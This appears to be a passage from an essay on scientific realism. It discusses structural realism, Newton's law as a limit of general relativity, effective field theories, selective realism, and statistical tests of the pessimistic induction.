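The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the argument from unconceived theories works only together with the older pessimistic induction. An unconceived theory would threaten our present account if it contradicted most of it, but much less if it kept most of that account and corrected the rest. Darwin didn't know about genes, but the biologists who discovered them kept his claims that species have common ancestors and that natural selection shapes them. The argument's strength therefore depends on how much of the old theory scientists usually keep.

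### Equations that outlived the ether

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that they keep the equations. In 1900 he told a congress of physicists in Paris that people who see only the ruins of old theories do not understand what theories are for. His main example was Fresnel's work on how much light a surface reflects. When light strikes a pane of glass head-on, Fresnel's equations give the reflected share as:

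reflected share = ((n − 1) ÷ (n + 1))²

Here n is the refractive index of the glass, the speed of light in air divided by its speed in the glass. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so each surface reflects (0.5 ÷ 2.5)², or 4 percent, of the light.

Fresnel derived his equations by treating light as a vibration of the ether. James Clerk Maxwell later treated it as a vibration of electric and magnetic fields, and his theory yields the same equations and the same 4 percent. Maxwell still believed in an ether, but his equations do not need one, and physicists eventually dropped it. Poincaré concluded that such equations describe real relations between things whose nature we cannot know.

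The philosopher John Worrall revived this idea in 1989 under the name structural realism. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Social Sciences (2012), he argues that fundamental physics has kept its mathematical structure for several centuries, even as its account of what exists has changed. This explains how the ether theory could succeed, since Fresnel had the relations right and was wrong only about the things they relate.

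One weakness is that few equations survive as neatly as Fresnel's. Newton's law of gravity survives only as an approximation, and much of nineteenth-century physics does not survive even as that. Laudan points out that physicists had laws about the ether's density and how it interacts with matter. A later theory without an ether cannot contain these laws, even approximately.

The other weakness is that a claim about structure alone is too easily true. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that if we claim only that some unseen things are related in a certain pattern, our claim is true almost automatically. For example, the claim that three things stand in some order is true of any three objects in a drawer, because we can always list them in some order. To rule out such cases we have to say which relations we mean, and then we are again describing what exists.

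### How Newton's law follows from Einstein's theory

Newton's law of gravity is the best-known example of an old equation that can be recovered from a new theory. In general relativity, clocks run more slowly near a mass, and this effect is almost enough to recover the law.

1. Take a clock at rest at a distance r from the center of a spherical body of mass M. Einstein's equations imply that it runs at √(1 − 2GM/(rc²)) times the rate of a clock far away. G is Newton's constant and c is the speed of light.
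2. In a weak field, GM/(rc²) is tiny. At Mercury's distance from the Sun it is about 2.5 parts in a hundred million. The rate is then very nearly 1 − GM/(rc²), because √(1 − 2x) is nearly 1 − x when x is small.
3. A body in free fall follows the straightest path through spacetime. If it moves much more slowly than light, this path depends almost entirely on how the rate of clocks changes from place to place. The body accelerates toward the region where clocks run more slowly, and its acceleration is c² times the change in the rate per meter.
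4. The rate changes by GM/(r²c²) per meter. Multiplying by c² gives an acceleration of GM/r², which is Newton's law.

At the Earth's surface, a clock runs faster by about 1.1 parts in 10¹⁶ for each meter it is raised. Multiplying this by the square of the speed of light gives 9.8 meters per second squared, the acceleration of a falling stone.

Step 3 also shows where Newton's law must fail. Light does not move slowly, so the curvature of space bends its path as much as the change in clock rates does. Starlight passing near the Sun therefore bends twice as much as a Newtonian calculation gives.

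The derivation of Newton's theory from general relativity recovers the equation for the planets' accelerations, but not the force that Newton thought caused them. Laudan says that an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory gives a value to every quantity in the old one. Newton's theory does not meet this condition, because general relativity has no force of gravity acting on a falling stone. The flat-Earth theory is related to the spherical-Earth theory in the same way. Geometry explains why a flat map of a small town is nearly exact, but this does not show that the Earth is partly flat.

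The survival of Newton's equation also provides less independent evidence than it seems to. Astronomers had found his law extremely accurate for most of the solar system, so any later theory that matched their observations had to yield nearly the same accelerations there. Survival of this kind mainly confirms that the old predictions were accurate. We need some further reason to treat accurate predictions as evidence about what exists.

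### Theories that imply their own limits

Newton could not have worked out where his law would fail, because that depends on the speed of light. Physicists can now estimate this in advance for many theories, known as effective field theories. These describe particles and forces in terms of fields that fill space, and they cover only processes below a certain energy.

Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactive decay is an early example of a theory from which physicists could infer its own limits. In it, a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and a very light neutral particle, all at a single point. A constant of about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV² sets the strength of the process (a GeV is a unit of energy, and a proton at rest has slightly less than one). The effect grows with the square of the energy, and at several hundred GeV the theory gives probabilities greater than 100 percent, so something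 new had to appear below that energy.

In 1983 physicists at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, found the W boson, a particle that carries the interaction and has a rest energy of about 80 GeV. Fermi's single point is really a very small region in which the W acts. The theory's relative error is roughly the square of the energy divided by 80 GeV:

| Energy of the process | Approximate error in Fermi's theory |
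|---|---|
| 0.001 GeV, typical of radioactive decay | 1 part in 6 billion |
| 8 GeV | 1 percent |
| 80 GeV | The theory no longer works |

Today physicists build such theories deliberately. They write down every term that the known symmetries allow, sort the terms by how quickly they shrink at low energies, and keep as many as they need for the accuracy they want.

General relativity can also be treated as an effective theory. Its quantum corrections become large only near 10¹⁹ GeV, far beyond any experiment, and for two bodies a meter apart they amount to something like one part in 10⁷⁰. So relativity and quantum mechanics work well together at ordinary energies and conflict only at extreme ones. This makes Deutsch's inference that both are presumably false look milder, since an effective theory already comes with limits on where it should be trusted.

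Effective theories partly answer Saatsi's complaint that scientists cannot tell how their theory is approximately true until they have its successor. Before anyone found the W boson, physicists knew an energy above which Fermi's theory could not hold. But this was only an upper limit, and the theory actually failed at a lower energy. Such estimates also assume that the general framework holds, and a theory nobody has conceived might overturn it. Similar reasoning has gone badly wrong at least once, because it leads physicists to expect an energy of empty space dozens of powers of ten larger than the observed value.

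We can also learn little about what exists at higher energies from the success of effective theories. Fermi's theory would look the same at low energies if a quite different heavy particle carried the interaction, provided the overall strength were the same. This is a physical reason why predictions can keep improving without revealing the underlying physics.

### Crediting only the parts that did the work

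The philosopher Stathis Psillos argues that old theories were partly right about what exists. In his view, a theory's success supports only the claims that scientists needed to derive its successful predictions. If later scientists kept those claims and dropped the ones they didn't need, then success was a sign of truth.

Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound fits this account well. Newton's method gives about 280 meters per second for air at the freezing point, but the measured speed is 331. Laplace saw that sound compresses air so quickly that the heat has no time to escape, which makes the air springier and raises the speed by a factor of √1.4, to 331. He believed that heat was a fluid, but his calculation depends only on quick compression warming the air, which physicists still accept.

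Kyle Stanford objects that the method is bound to find that the parts of an old theory that produced its success were true, because we use present theories to decide both which parts were true and which produced the success. Psillos answers that we can identify the sources of success without the later theory. Einstein, for example, could see that Newton's law of attraction accounted for most of the shift in Mercury's perihelion, and he required his own theory to recover that law.

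A fair test would ask scientists to name the essential parts of a theory before its successor appears. Maxwell came close to doing this when he remarked, as Laudan recalls, that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics, but physicists later discarded it.

Vickers and Alai have made the method stricter by giving a claim no credit if some weaker claim that follows from it would have been enough for the prediction. The ether therefore earns no credit for the bright spot, since the weaker claim that light is a wave is enough to predict it. The drawback, as Vickers notes, is that one can often weaken a claim until only its mathematical structure is left. This happened in Saatsi's example of the hidden network, where success depended only on a number being prime.

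This approach supports the claim that old theories got some things right besides their predictions. But in fundamental physics little besides the predictions survives, and scientists tend to identify the surviving parts late. More survives in other fields. When geologists gave up the theory that continents are fixed, they kept most of what they knew about continents and rocks.

### Counting theories instead of choosing them

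Laudan chose his examples, so they cannot show how often successful theories fail. Two philosophers have tried to replace examples with numbers.

Fahrbach notes that the number of journal articles has doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries, and that the number of scientists has grown at a similar rate. He infers that scientists have done at least 80 percent of all their work since 1950 and at least 95 percent since 1915. Laudan's twelve theories were all abandoned more than a century ago, when scientists had done at most 5 percent of that work. Fahrbach lists evolution, the periodic table, and the germ theory of infectious disease among the successful theories that have been stable through the recent period.

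He also works out what the old rate of change would imply today. Theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. He says scientists now publish over 6 million a year, so at that rate we should see a revolution every other month, but we do not.

The calculation assumes that an article today tests theories as severely as one did in 1850. The philosopher Florian Müller objects that basic results usually take much less work to establish than advances in a mature field. If so, a million modern articles may test a theory less severely than a few thousand old ones did.

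The philosopher Brad Wray pointed out in 2013 that earlier scientists could have made the same argument. If the amount of work doubles every 20 years, at any date seven eighths of it was done in the previous 60 years. A physicist in 1890 could have said that most of physics was recent and that Newton's mechanics had survived all of it, and relativity would have proved him wrong within 15 years. In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science* (2018), Wray described such arguments as a tacit claim that the present is privileged. But a biologist in 1890 who made the same argument about evolution or cells would have been right.

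Geologists gave up fixed continents in the 1960s, within the period Fahrbach calls stable, although Laudan regards their earlier theories as highly successful. Fahrbach allows for one or two such exceptions. He also leaves fundamental physics off his list because he says its theories have special problems and need separate treatment, so his conclusion doesn't cover the theories that Popper and Deutsch mostly write about.

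For *The Pessimistic Induction* (2012), Moti Mizrahi searched four Oxford reference works for the word "theory", found 124 instances and drew 40 of them at random. For *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, he searched three of these works for "theory", "entity" and "posit" and drew 40 of 1,046 entries at random.

| Sample of 40 | Accepted today | Abandoned | Debated |
|---|---|---|---|
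| Instances of "theory" | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| Theoretical entities and other posits | 32 | 3 | 5 |

In both samples, scientists abandoned far fewer than six theories for every one they kept. But *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a philosopher's blog post, notes that three of the four works describe present-day science, so they are less likely to include discarded theories. The post adds that scientists have had less time to find evidence against recent theories, and that some of the sampled theories are probably not fundamental. The later sample includes "atom", "enzyme" and "oxidation", which are hardly theories.

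Mizrahi also took 50 search results from physics journals, found 42 things in them that he counts as currently accepted, and compared these with the 12 abandoned ones on Laudan's list. This comparison proves nothing, because Laudan was giving examples and never claimed that his list was complete. Mizrahi's 42 also include the multiverse, which he classed as debated in his other sample.

The main problem is that these samples count what scientists accept now, while the question is whether scientists will go on accepting it. Someone who sampled a physics dictionary from 1890 would have counted the ether as accepted. A better study would draw theories at random from a textbook of that time and check how many are still accepted today.

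Alai's calculation about Neptune overlooked how rare true hypotheses may be, and the pessimists can make the same mistake. The philosopher Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that a long list of successful but false theories may show only that true theories used to be rare, not that success is a bad test of truth. But his argument supports present theories only if a larger share of the theories scientists propose are now true, which the pessimists doubt.

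The evidence differs by subject. Scientists' accounts of cells, molecules and continents have kept most of their objects for a century or more and added detail. In 1823 two chemists were almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the coloring matter of blood, but about forty years later others had isolated and analyzed it. Accounts of what light and gravity ultimately are have changed much more, with no clear direction.

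### Improvement without end

Laudan called his target "convergent" realism, but the less-wrong view requires only that later theories be closer to the truth than earlier ones, not that the series converge. A few made-up series show that getting closer at each step doesn't imply getting as close to the truth as one likes, or the reverse. The numbers stand for the distance from the truth.

| Distances of successive theories | Is each theory better than the last? | Do they converge on the truth? |
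|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 1 1/2, 1 1/3, 1 1/4, … | Yes | No, the distance never falls below 1 |
| 1, 2, 1/2, 1, 1/4, 1/2, … | No, every other one is worse | Yes |

Theories could improve forever without ever getting closer to the truth than some fixed distance. They could also converge on the truth even if half of all changes made them worse.

People inside such a series would find it hard to tell which one they were in. In the series that never falls below 1, the corrections shrink from 1/2 to 1/6 to 1/12, so the theories do converge, but not on the truth. The corrections to the shape of the Earth that Asimov describes also shrink, but there we know the remaining error is small because satellites measure the shape directly. No instrument measures how far curved spacetime is from whatever gravity really is.

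Physicists have wrongly thought before that they had found nearly all the basic principles. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that they had firmly established most of the great principles, and that they should look for future discoveries in the sixth decimal place. Within about thirty years physicists had developed relativity and quantum mechanics.

Deutsch expects no final theory. He thinks people can keep improving their explanations without limit, and that every solution brings new problems. The history of science is consistent with this view, but also with the view that there is a final theory, because a few centuries of theories cannot show whether the series ends. Effective theories leave the question open too. Each one may rest on another that holds at higher energies, and the sequence may stop at a final theory or go on forever.

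If science goes on forever, it is harder to picture its progress as a shrinking distance from the truth. Suppose scientists have wrong answers to infinitely many questions about the world, and each year they correct one without spoiling any others. Each year's theory is then truer than the last, because it answers one more question correctly and none worse. But infinitely many wrong answers always remain, and some may never be corrected.
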